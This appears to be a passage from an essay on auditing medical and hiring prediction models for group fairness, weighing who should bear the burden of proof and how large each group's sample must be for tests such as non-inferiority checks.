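Himmelreich and colleagues call these the optimist's and the pessimist's approach, and use them to judge whether a model is accurate enough for every group. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 50 people. By their formulas, the optimist rejects the model only if it is right for 29 people or fewer, while the pessimist accepts it only if it is right for 40 or more. If it is right for 30 to 39 people, the optimist accepts it and the pessimist rejects it.

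Laws don't always specify which approach to use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, and the city's rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave key elements of this requirement open, and that how they are filled in can lead to very different outcomes.

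The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer controls the data and patients can't run the audit. If the law presumes a model is harmless, a developer can avoid an unfavorable finding by testing few people from small groups. Requiring the developer to show a benefit gives it a reason to collect more data. The argument is strongest for attributes that are sensitive or costly to obtain. Cornelis and colleagues likewise expect a practitioner who can't verify a benefit to keep the generic model.

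But the generic model can also do harm. In the breast cancer study, leaving out race made the model badly underestimate Black women's risk. The study had data on more than 900,000 women. With a few thousand, a strict burden of proof could have kept race out of the model even though it was needed. That burden of proof would also block many modest improvements, because verifying a 1-point gain in eight groups takes roughly 100,000 people, even when the models disagree on only 10% of them.

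A more practical rule would require the developer to show that no group loses more than a stated amount of accuracy. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and the supplement by Monteiro Paes and colleagues describes a version of it. If a group's true gain is zero and the models disagree on 10% of people, ruling out a 5-point loss requires about 250 people from that group. The smallest group in the income audit had 248. An 80% chance that all eight groups pass would require about 500 people in each.

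The stated amount has to be small enough to protect people. With 50 people, the developer could reliably rule out only losses above about 11 points, and few patients would accept that as a safeguard. For a group that small, the developer should keep the generic model unless it has strong outside evidence, such as a larger study of similar patients, that the attribute helps.
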